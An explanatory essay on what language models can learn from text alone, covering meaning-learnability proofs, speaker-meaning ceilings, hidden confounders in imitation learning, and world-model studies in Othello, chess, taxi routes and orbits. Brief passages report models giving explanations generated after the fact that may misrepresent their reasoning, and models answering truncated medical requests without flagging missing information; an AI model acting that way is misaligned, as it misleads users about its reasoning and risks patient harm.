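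The learner succeeds for every language that is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is an example, because 2+6 is 8 in every sum. Given an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first yes and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. For both 2+6 and 4+4 the search stops at "8", so they get the same representation and the second program calls them equal. (The search always ends, because if nothing else matches, it eventually gets to the expression itself.)

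This gives the learner a complete record of which expressions are equivalent, but nothing in it connects 8 with the number of legs on a spider. The result therefore supports Piantadosi and Hill's point about relations but doesn't answer Harnad's.

The method fails once an expression can take different values in different places, as variables do in code and pronouns do in English. The counterexample is a set of short Python programs with a hidden constant M. Each program defines a function that checks whether a number *n* is less than M, and the learner has to work out when that function is equivalent to the word True. Suppose M is infinite, and the learner tries *n* = 5, 100 and 1,000,000, finds the two equivalent each time, and stops. If M were 1,000,001, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representation, but the check would be False at *n* = 1,000,001. However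 many questions the learner asks before it stops, its representation will be wrong for some value of M.

Anyone who knew M could run all of these programs, and Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. Their proof requires that *n* have no upper limit. They point out in a footnote that with a limit, the learner can find what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions if the limit is one million. Their definition also permits no mistakes, so human speakers would fail it too.

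They write that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expect a similar result to hold there. The theorem does refute the idea that meaning can always be learned from enough text, at least when the meaning of words depends on context and the standard is perfection. It doesn't show how often a reader of English would face this problem.

### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

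Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, take up speaker meaning, and they arrive at a number that researchers can compare with a model's score. Their account uses three variables:

- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
- U is the utterance, the words the speaker produces.
- C is the context, which covers everything except the current utterance, including who is speaking, what is in view and what people said earlier.

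The context affects both what a speaker wants to convey and how much they can leave unsaid. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the listener shares this context.

H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains once a listener has the words. It splits into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for a listener who has both the words and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it's small, because people usually understand each other. I(M;C|U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words.

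Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun, so a person can ask "have chewing gum?" and leave the listener to work out who is supposed to have it. Suppose four pronouns are equally likely across all the times people say this. Then the uncertainty about the meaning given only the words, H(M|U), is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If anyone at the dinner table would know who the speaker meant, the uncertainty given both the words and the context, H(M|U,C), is zero, and the context supplies both bits. If the situation still leaves two equally likely candidates, the context supplies one bit and one bit of uncertainty remains.

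A reader who has only U can't get at the part that the context supplies, whatever that reader has learned beforehand. Cheng and Cotterell turn this into a ceiling with Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates remaining uncertainty to the rate of error. With |M| possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one satisfies

*p* ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(*p*)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that happens with probability *p*. Since *p* appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest *p* for which the inequality holds, and a computer can find it by trial and error.

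With ten possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty, the denominator is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. At *p* = 0.865, H₂(*p*) is about 0.571, and the right-hand side is 1 − (1 − 0.571)/3.17 ≈ 0.865, so the upper bound on the score is 0.865. A reader can reach it if one meaning has a probability of 0.865 and the other nine have 0.015 each. But two equally likely meanings also leave one bit of uncertainty, and then the best possible score is 0.5. The theorem still holds in that case, but the bound is loose.

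Some meanings vary continuously, as shades of colour do, so answers can't be expected to match them exactly. Cheng and Cotterell therefore count an answer as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the target. They then pick as many reference points as can fit at least twice that distance apart, and apply the same inequality to the task of naming the reference point nearest the target.

The ceiling held in artificial languages built so that some words meant nothing without the context. The next tests used two human datasets and six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the models had also been trained on images.

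The Mandarin data consisted of 904,996 lines of television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. Cheng and Cotterell trained probes on a sample of these lines to identify the true pronoun, out of twelve, from a model's internal activity. A simple baseline that picks the pronoun in the line, or defaults to "I" if there isn't one, is right 85% of the time. The models did not do much better, and none passed the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

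These scores look high because most of the lines contain the answer. If the baseline gets all of those lines right, it is right on only about 26% of the lines with a dropped pronoun, while the ceiling would allow 65% to 70%. The models are therefore well below the ceiling, and the test is weaker evidence about the limit than the headline figures suggest. The ceiling may also be too low. The paper counts 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. A ceiling computed from those 13 forms would ignore the other words in the line, which the models had as input.

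The colour data came from a game in which two people saw the same three colour chips. One described a target chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the other clicked on the chip they thought was meant. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and trained networks to recover the target's colour from the description alone. They allowed an error of 0.2, with each of the three colour coordinates running from 0 to 1. Every model scored below the ceiling of 0.70. That ceiling is approximate because Cheng and Cotterell had to estimate the remaining uncertainty from a trained classifier's loss.

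Cheng and Cotterell concede that larger models might get closer to the ceiling. Training on images didn't help much with the pronouns, which makes sense, because those models also had only the words to use during the test.

### A line alone and a line in a document

The theorem shows that a model can't recover from the text alone what a speaker meant on one occasion. Neither can a person. A native speaker of Mandarin who found "have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper couldn't tell who was supposed to have it. Cheng and Cotterell's title refers to learning from textual corpora, and they argue that a system can't learn what it can't represent. But it doesn't follow from the theorem that a model can't learn what the words mean, or that it would do worse than a person given the same slip of paper.

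A language model also seldom gets a single line by itself. C includes the earlier conversation, which a model that reads the whole script has in its input. If T is the text before the line, the ceiling depends on H(M|U,T), which is never larger than H(M|U) and is often much smaller. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an example of how much a single earlier word can affect a prediction. A predictor that uses only the last few words of a passage may miss that the scene takes place in a bar, and could continue it with "three course menu". This fits the gains from longer context that Scheibner and colleagues measured.

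How much context a writer includes depends on who they expect to read the text. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to tell his co-worker to bring him one. The builder doesn't describe the building site because his co-worker is standing on it, but a novelist would have to describe it for readers. The ceiling should therefore matter most for subtitles, chat logs and transcripts, and least for books and encyclopaedias. Cheng and Cotterell leave the case with added context to future work, so no one has yet measured how quickly the ceiling rises as a model reads more of the document.

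### Many procedures for one text

Context can narrow down what a writer meant, but it usually reveals less about how the writer worked something out. Three people might each write "25 × 16 = 400". One multiplied 25 by 10 and by 6 and added the results, another noticed that four 25s make 100 and took four of those, and the third remembered the answer. A model that gives the line a high probability has the same low loss on it whichever person's method it resembles. In general, if two procedures give every possible text the same probability, no amount of text can provide evidence for one over the other.

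Human methods are rarely that evenly matched, because they go wrong in different ways. Someone adding 250 and 150 might forget to carry and write 300, but someone multiplying 100 by 4 is unlikely to make that mistake. A large collection of wrong answers therefore carries some information about the methods behind them, as in Kulveit's subtraction example. Text can rule out many methods this way, but it can't distinguish between those that lead to the same right and wrong answers equally often. It also usually doesn't record how long the writer took or where she hesitated, which psychologists use to tell methods apart. The network's design and training determine which of the remaining methods it uses, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out which one that is.

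Proofs that prediction recovers the structure behind a text leave open how a model computes its predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) includes such a proof for simple worlds with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a turnstile that is either locked or open. A model recovers such a world if, at every point, it gives some probability to each move the rules permit and none to any other. But "recovers" means only that the model permits the same sequences of moves as the world does. A program that kept track of whether the turnstile was locked would meet this definition, and so would a less efficient one that reread all the earlier moves before each new one.

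*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) comes closer to establishing a match in content. It assumes that hidden concepts lie behind the text and that, once these are known, the earlier words give no further help in predicting the next one. Under these and other assumptions, it derives a direct link between the internal activity of an ideal predictor and the probabilities of the possible concepts. Text full of omissions and in-jokes may not satisfy the assumptions. Even where they hold, the model could arrive at the concepts through a different process from the one people use.

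Text can lead readers to assume a step that never took place. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a model that is told to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". A person who replies "DONE" and later reveals "seven" was presumably thinking of seven all along. An identical transcript from a model is no evidence that it had chosen a number before it was asked, because the question adds new tokens to the text and the model computes its answer from a state that includes them. The paper makes the same point about a model's explanations of its choices, since the model may generate the reason only after the choice is in the text.

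The order in which people write things down can also push a network towards the wrong procedure. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a simple task in which this happens. The model gets a map with several paths leading out from a central point, and has to write out the path to a named endpoint. A sensible person starts from the endpoint, follows the only path back to the centre, and then writes the route forwards. In training, the network sees the correct route so far and predicts the next stop. After the first step that's trivial, because each stop leads to only one other. The network learns to read the next stop off the map and never learns to trace the path back, so when it has to produce a whole route itself, it can only guess the first step. The paper compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him.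 Every route in the training data was correct, but none of them contained the backward search that a person would use to find it. (The paper also reports some success with a form of training that hides the earlier stops.)

### What the writer saw

Writers also rely on information that they leave out of the text. Suppose a doctor's note describes a fall on an outstretched hand and a tender wrist, then gives the X-ray result, and 30 of every 100 notes that begin this way report a fracture. A perfect predictor correctly gives "fracture" a probability of 0.3. If it has to write such notes itself, it will report a fracture for about three patients in ten, because it has learned to make the doctor's assertion without looking at the X-ray that justified it.

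Researchers have studied the same problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) formalises it for an expert whose actions depend partly on context missing from the recordings. Even unlimited recordings would then reveal only how the expert acts on average across the hidden contexts (the 0.3 in the doctor's case), not the expert's full rule.

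A learner can also attribute an action to the wrong cause. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the wind affects both an expert's turns and the compass. A learner who sees the compass but not the wind may conclude that the expert steers by the compass.

A longer record can help a learner infer what the expert knew. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden facts that the expert could see from those that nobody saw, because the expert's earlier actions provide some evidence of what the expert knew. If an earlier line says that the doctor sent for a plaster cast, a reader can guess what the X-ray showed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that can perform as well as the expert even when some causes are hidden, though equal performance doesn't mean that the learner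 has found the expert's reasons.

Inferring hidden facts from past actions goes wrong when the actions are the learner's own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so someone who sees the expert choose box 1 can be sure the prize is there. A model trained on recordings of the expert can't see where the prize is, so when it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

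If θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the choice of box 1, then P(θ = 1 | *a*) = 1 when the expert chooses. When the model chooses without knowing θ, the right quantity is P(θ = 1 | do(*a*)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2, where "do" marks an action that, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on the hidden fact. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't distinguish the two, because a word looks the same in the text whoever wrote it. After writing "fracture", the model goes on to write about a plaster cast and a follow-up appointment with the confidence that would be appropriate if a doctor had written the word, even though the patient's chance of having a fracture is still 0.3.

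Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They demonstrated it with five imaginary slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model's expert picked the best machine 60% of the time. When the model treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, in one case playing it in 19 of 20 rounds. When it treated only the payouts as evidence, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are very few, but the argument about the boxes doesn't depend on them.

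As a remedy, they propose letting the model make its own choices during training while an expert shows what she would have done at each point. This generally can't be done with recordings, which contain only the situations that the expert's own choices led to. For language models, they expect the effect to be small when the text contains a lot of information about the hidden facts and large when it contains little.

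That analysis dates from before ChatGPT, and post-training can now reward a model for pointing out that it hasn't seen the X-ray. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) suggests that current models still don't reliably point out such gaps. The researchers cut off the second half of a user's last message and checked whether the model flagged the missing information or asked about it. In one case, GPT-5.5 was asked for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression and gave a detailed one without mentioning that key clinical information might be missing. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that the message broke off and answered anyway. The paper warns that some of these answers are reasonable, and finds that how safe a model appears depends on who judges it. Post-training that favours helpful-looking answers could also produce this behaviour, so these cases are consistent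 with Ortega's account but don't confirm it.

Corielli (2026), in *Why language models fail when context matters most*, argues that next-token prediction as a whole is correct only when the text is a sufficient statistic for the relevant circumstances, meaning that also knowing the facts, the intentions and the setting would not improve the prediction. Corielli thinks this condition typically fails.

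The condition is strict, but falling short of it is a matter of degree, measured by how many bits knowing the missing circumstances would improve the prediction. For most words in the doctor's note, that number is close to zero. For whether the note reports a fracture, which determines the patient's treatment, it is H₂(0.3), or about 0.88 bits. Corielli's remedy is to let the model search documents or use other software, which brings the missing circumstances back into the text. A model that fetches the radiologist's report before writing the note doesn't have to guess what the X-ray showed.

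## Models trained only on records of games, routes and orbits

Both players in a game of Othello see the whole board, and anyone with the list of moves can work out where every disc lies, so the record has no missing evidence like the doctor's X-ray. Researchers can therefore compare what a network has learned from game records alone with the true position. They also know the rules, so they can test the network in situations that no training record contains. Taxi routes through a fixed street map and simulated planetary orbits offer the same advantages. Most of the networks in these experiments are designed like language models, but their tokens encode moves, turns or coordinates instead of prose.

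### Recovering the Othello board

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the colour of a disc late in the game can depend on many earlier moves. A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, not the colour changes.

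Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on transcripts of Othello games. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with an arbitrary number, so the input did not indicate that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. On games it had not seen, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

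Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

Predicting legal moves shows only that the network's output is right, so the researchers then looked for the board inside the network. For each square, they trained a probe to read from the network's internal activity whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. A slightly more powerful probe, itself a tiny neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong more than 25% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error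 on the trained network didn't come from the probe alone.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity partway through the computation until the probe reported a different state for one square, then let the network finish. In 1,000 positions, the predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. They repeated the test with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised the next moves, and the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

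Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it was linear and that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" when it is Black's turn and "yours" when it is White's, so a linear probe for "black" has to match a signal that reverses after every move. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, and the researchers could change the network's predictions by adding and subtracting simple vectors. This made the original finding that the network represents the board more convincing, because a linear probe is much less able to compute the board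 itself.

Later studies suggest that the result doesn't depend on one particular network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions, and even a single-layer one predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A four-layer network responded to edits to its internal representation of the board much as the original eight-layer one did. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Adam Karvonen extended the method to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). His network was trained only on the text of chess games, but its activity contained both the position on the board and an estimate of the players' skill. The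 transcripts didn't include the players' skill, but knowing it helps to predict their next moves.

### Many local rules

In the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, these networks first update their representation of the board, then use it to predict the legal moves. Each step seems to consist of a great many small rules. One rule might be that C4 is legal if it is empty, D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds one's own. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued for this view, and the 2025 paper offers an automatic way to find neurons that follow such rules.

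The small rules are compatible with a world model, although people sometimes present them as evidence against one, because applying a rule about D4 and E4 requires information about what is on those squares. A person checking whether C4 is legal also looks along the lines that lead out from it. But a person has one idea, trapping, and can apply it anywhere, including on a ten-by-ten board. A network that has learned the idea separately for each group of squares has the same knowledge as a player about the usual board, but lacks the procedure it would need to play on a larger one.

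### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the source of the turnstile proof, also tests networks on a much larger world, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks trained without seeing the map, on sequences that each named a start and a destination and then listed the turns between them as compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

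The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Their next turn was legal nearly every time, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

But checking one turn at a time is a weak test, as the paper shows with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column is legal until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

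The researchers therefore compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same onward routes should be possible after both. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on shortest routes with traffic scored 0.05, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' routes. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

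Detours had a large effect on two of the networks. The researchers replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to about two thirds, and replacing 10% cut it to less than a tenth. The network trained on random wandering did far better, with 74% of its routes valid even when three quarters of the turns were random replacements.

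### A good map and a lost driver

The drawn map could be wrong because the network has a bad map, or because it has a good map but tracks its position on it badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the network trained on random wandering. One kind of probe, reading the network's internal activity, could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A second kind predicted which intersection a turn would lead to, and was right for 89% of the streets tested.

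They also edited the network's encoding of the taxi's position, as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. In scenes where the taxi was one turn from its destination, they changed the activity to encode another intersection that was also one turn away but in a different direction. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the edit encoded a random intersection. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

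The drawn map looked so bad because many of the network's codes for intersections overlap. The network has to fit about 4,500 of these codes into a small part of its activity. The code for the true position is usually strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. But it weakens on long rides when the taxi is still far from its destination, and the code for another intersection can then become stronger and make the network more likely to choose a turn that doesn't exist at the true position. Training contained almost no such rides. A typical training ride started nine moves from its destination, while a typical ride in the map-drawing test started 32 moves away.

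Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar codes, so when the network confuses two of them, the turn it produces is often still legal.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the code for the true position should reduce failures. Doing so raised the share of test rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two thirds of the failures. On a harsh detour test, it raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%, removing about a quarter of the failures, so a weak position signal at that layer doesn't fully explain the failures on that test.

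Only the network trained on random wandering had a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 13% and 17% of intersections with the same reliability in the two networks trained on shortest routes. The original verdict looks right for those two, which had a sense of direction but not much of a map.

### Expert records and random records

The taxi researchers found the same pattern when they applied their tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. One test measured whether a network treats two openings alike when they lead to the same position. The network trained on random games scored 0.98, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal moves, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games without an illegal move,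 and the other completed only 5%.

Records of good play and sensible driving are a poor source for learning the rules because they leave out many possible moves and turns. A shortest route through Manhattan doesn't show what happens after a wrong turn, and a championship game seldom shows the position after a silly move. A network can predict such records well without learning about these situations, and it then fails when someone puts it in one.

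The random records were also much larger, which could account for some of the difference. There were 20 million random Othello games but only about 110,000 championship games, and 4.7 billion tokens of random wandering but only 120 million of shortest routes. Quantity alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. The routes with simulated traffic came to 1.7 billion tokens, about 14 times as many as the shortest routes, and a larger network trained on them was no better at recognising when two routes had led to the same place. People also write with a purpose, and in this respect ordinary prose is more like the championship games than the random ones.

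### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century the astronomer Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but not to explain why. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law for the force between two bodies:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws, and so do the answers to many questions unrelated to planets.

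In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's laws. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

The researchers then trained the network further on a new task and tested it on cases it hadn't seen. A learner that understands gravity should need only a few examples to calculate forces, because force depends in a simple way on things it already keeps track of. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the planets' orbits. The network predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A very simple method did well with the same examples when the researchers gave it the true masses, positions and velocities.

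In a larger version of the experiment, researchers trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move in the same proportion, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, and the network may have had no way to infer the masses. The first test avoids most of this problem, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each sequence so that only their directions and relative sizes mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses, and gave it the answer at two points on every test orbit. The fitted formula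 was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, in which the force at least gets weaker with distance, though at the wrong rate.

Whether a network arrives at Newton's law depends partly on how much of the record it can see. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repeated the experiment with changes to how the network handled coordinates. With a long stretch of each orbit to look at, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and read off the next one, as Kepler might have. When it could see only the last two positions, it learned a Newtonian method. Two positions are enough for that, because over a short time step Δ*t*

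next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + *a* × Δ*t*²

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. Two points and the position of the sun don't determine an ellipse, however, so with so little of the record the geometric method isn't available.

More data per prediction thus led the network away from the deeper theory. An ellipse predicts an orbit well, so a network that has learned one can't lower its loss by also working out the forces. Newton had other reasons to work them out, such as wanting to explain falling objects on Earth.

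Vafa and colleagues gave networks trained on Othello a similar test. For each new task, they randomly assigned an answer to every board position and checked whether a network gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same position. On their measure, the kind of network that Li and colleagues used scored 0.703 and an untrained copy scored 0.708, so learning Othello hadn't made the network any more likely to treat such move orders alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the board it wrote still allowed exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that these networks often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

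This result doesn't contradict Li's, because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that the network's activity represents the board and that the network uses this representation to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues gave a network a few examples of a new task and showed that it doesn't necessarily build on the board, whereas a person who knew the position would naturally start from it.

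### Playing better than the players in the record

The networks in these examples fall short of whatever produced their training records, but a network can also do better. In chess, one has been measured playing better than the people whose games it learned from. The reason is simpler than the earlier argument that human ability doesn't limit prediction, which was about what training rewards.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on the text of chess games from Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The training data did not include the rules, the ratings or pictures of the board. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two networks both reached about 1,500, well above anyone in their training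 data.

They did so only when the researchers changed how the networks picked their moves. A setting called temperature, *τ*, adjusts a network's probabilities before it picks a move. Each probability is raised to the power 1/*τ*, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At *τ* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As *τ* approaches zero, the network picks its most likely move almost every time.

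Suppose that in some position each player plays the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A network that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives the right move a probability of 0.6 and each wrong move 0.1.

- At *τ* = 1, the network is right 60% of the time, just like the players.
- At *τ* = 0.5, it is right 0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36/0.40 = 90% of the time.
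- As *τ* approaches zero, it is always right.

At low *τ*, the network in effect chooses the most popular move among the players. They agree on the right move more than on any particular mistake, so the most popular move is the right one. At *τ* = 1, the network plays like an average of the players, so it can't beat the best of them.

The same thing works for specialists. Suppose one player always finds the right move in endgames and picks randomly among five moves in openings, while another does the reverse. In an endgame, the first is right 100% of the time and the second 20%, so averaging the two gives the right move a probability of 0.6 and each wrong move 0.1, as before. The same is true in openings. Each player is right 60% of the time overall, but the most likely move is always right.

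Errors that the players share don't cancel out. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, that mistake is the network's most likely move. Lowering the temperature until the network always plays its most likely move would take it from 40% right to 0% in that position.

| What the players do (invented figures) | Network right at *τ* = 1 | Network right as *τ* approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
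| 60% right, errors spread over four moves | 60% | 100% |
| 30% right, errors spread over four moves | 30% | 100% |
| 40% right, all others make the same error | 40% | 0% |

In real games, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move for the network trained on players rated up to 1,000, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, since weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and a vote removes blunders that only a few of them would make.

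The effect vanished in the third network, which was trained on players rated up to 1,500 and played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. Stronger players would then share more of their errors, or at least more of their choices. In support, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less in the data with the higher rating limit. They could measure this only in positions that came up at least 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

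A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), distinguishes this removal of errors from two other ways a network can outperform its sources. It can draw on each expert's strengths, which requires experts to produce data mostly within their own speciality. It can also combine skills that no single expert combined, which requires varied data with some examples of such combinations. The framework doesn't cover discovering a new skill. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that their result is no evidence that a network can find solutions beyond any human expert.

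### Playing like people and playing well

A strong chess program imitates people poorly because it doesn't make their mistakes. To imitate people better, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, created Maia, a set of networks that each predict the moves of players in one band of ratings. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the set with a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings, so it can predict what a beginner or an expert would do in the same position. *Playing Dumb* (2026) lists 11 rating categories, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above.

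Maia-2 predicts the exact move about 53% of the time. A perfect score isn't possible, because two players with the same rating often choose differently, and so may one player on different days. Some of the moves it misses depend on things that the position doesn't show. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that also takes into account the earlier moves and the time. It predicts 55% of moves, against 48% for a version that sees only the position. These figures are only roughly comparable with Maia-2's 53%, which comes from its own paper. Players also have personal habits, and *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training on one player's games can raise accuracy for that player by 4 or 5 percentage points, though this took at least 5,000 games. *Matilda* also names Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe and colleagues, 2026), as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

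Accuracy of this kind is a slightly misleading measure of how humanlike a network is. In the example with the 60% players, a network that always picks the right move matches a player's move 60% of the time. A network that picks moves exactly as often as the players do matches only 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%. The first network scores higher even though it never makes a mistake and plays like none of the players. Telling which network is more like a person would require looking at whole games, or at how often each kind of mistake occurs.

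The game of Go provides the clearest evidence that a program can play better while playing less like a human. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) compares it with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but played much better. Go players who want a humanlike opponent still need a different network, and KataGo, another strong Go program, has a separate one that imitates people of a given strength and era.

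*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) offers a small hint that a network can also resemble people in how it chooses moves. When the researchers set Maia-3 to imitate higher-rated players, it used deeper layers of the network. They note that human players also plan further ahead as they improve. But using deeper layers isn't the same as planning further ahead, and a harder computation might need them whatever method the network used.

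### Records that leave moves out

In these small worlds, a network could recover the state from the record when the record determined that state, the examples covered the world widely, and predicting the next token required telling one state from another. Random Othello games and random wandering met all three conditions. Shortest routes and championship games determine the state just as well, but they cover too little of the world. The orbits were varied and complete, but predicting them didn't require the concept of force.

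Prose often fails the first of these conditions. An Othello transcript contains every move, so the position is always clear. If someone deleted every third move, the remaining list would fit many different boards, and no network could determine with certainty which was right. Writers often leave out steps in the same way. "She got home from the shop and put the milk in the fridge" omits paying for the milk, unlocking the front door and opening the fridge. Readers know these things happened because they have done them. A text-only model has to infer them from other texts whose writers mentioned them, perhaps because the card machine was broken or the fridge wouldn't shut.

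But prose, unlike the game records, often describes the state of things directly and sometimes explains how it came about. An Othello transcript lists only the moves, so the network has to infer from them that C4 is now black. A text-only model's training data can include a statement that the shop was shut and the milk had gone off, or a single paragraph giving the rules of Othello, including the one about trapping.

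## Knowledge of things never sensed, in blind people and text-only models

The philosopher John Locke doubted that someone blind from birth could learn much from reading what color things are. He thought she could repeat that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" was the way a marigold feels. The same doubt applies to text-only models, but for every sense rather than just sight.

### What blind adults know about how animals look

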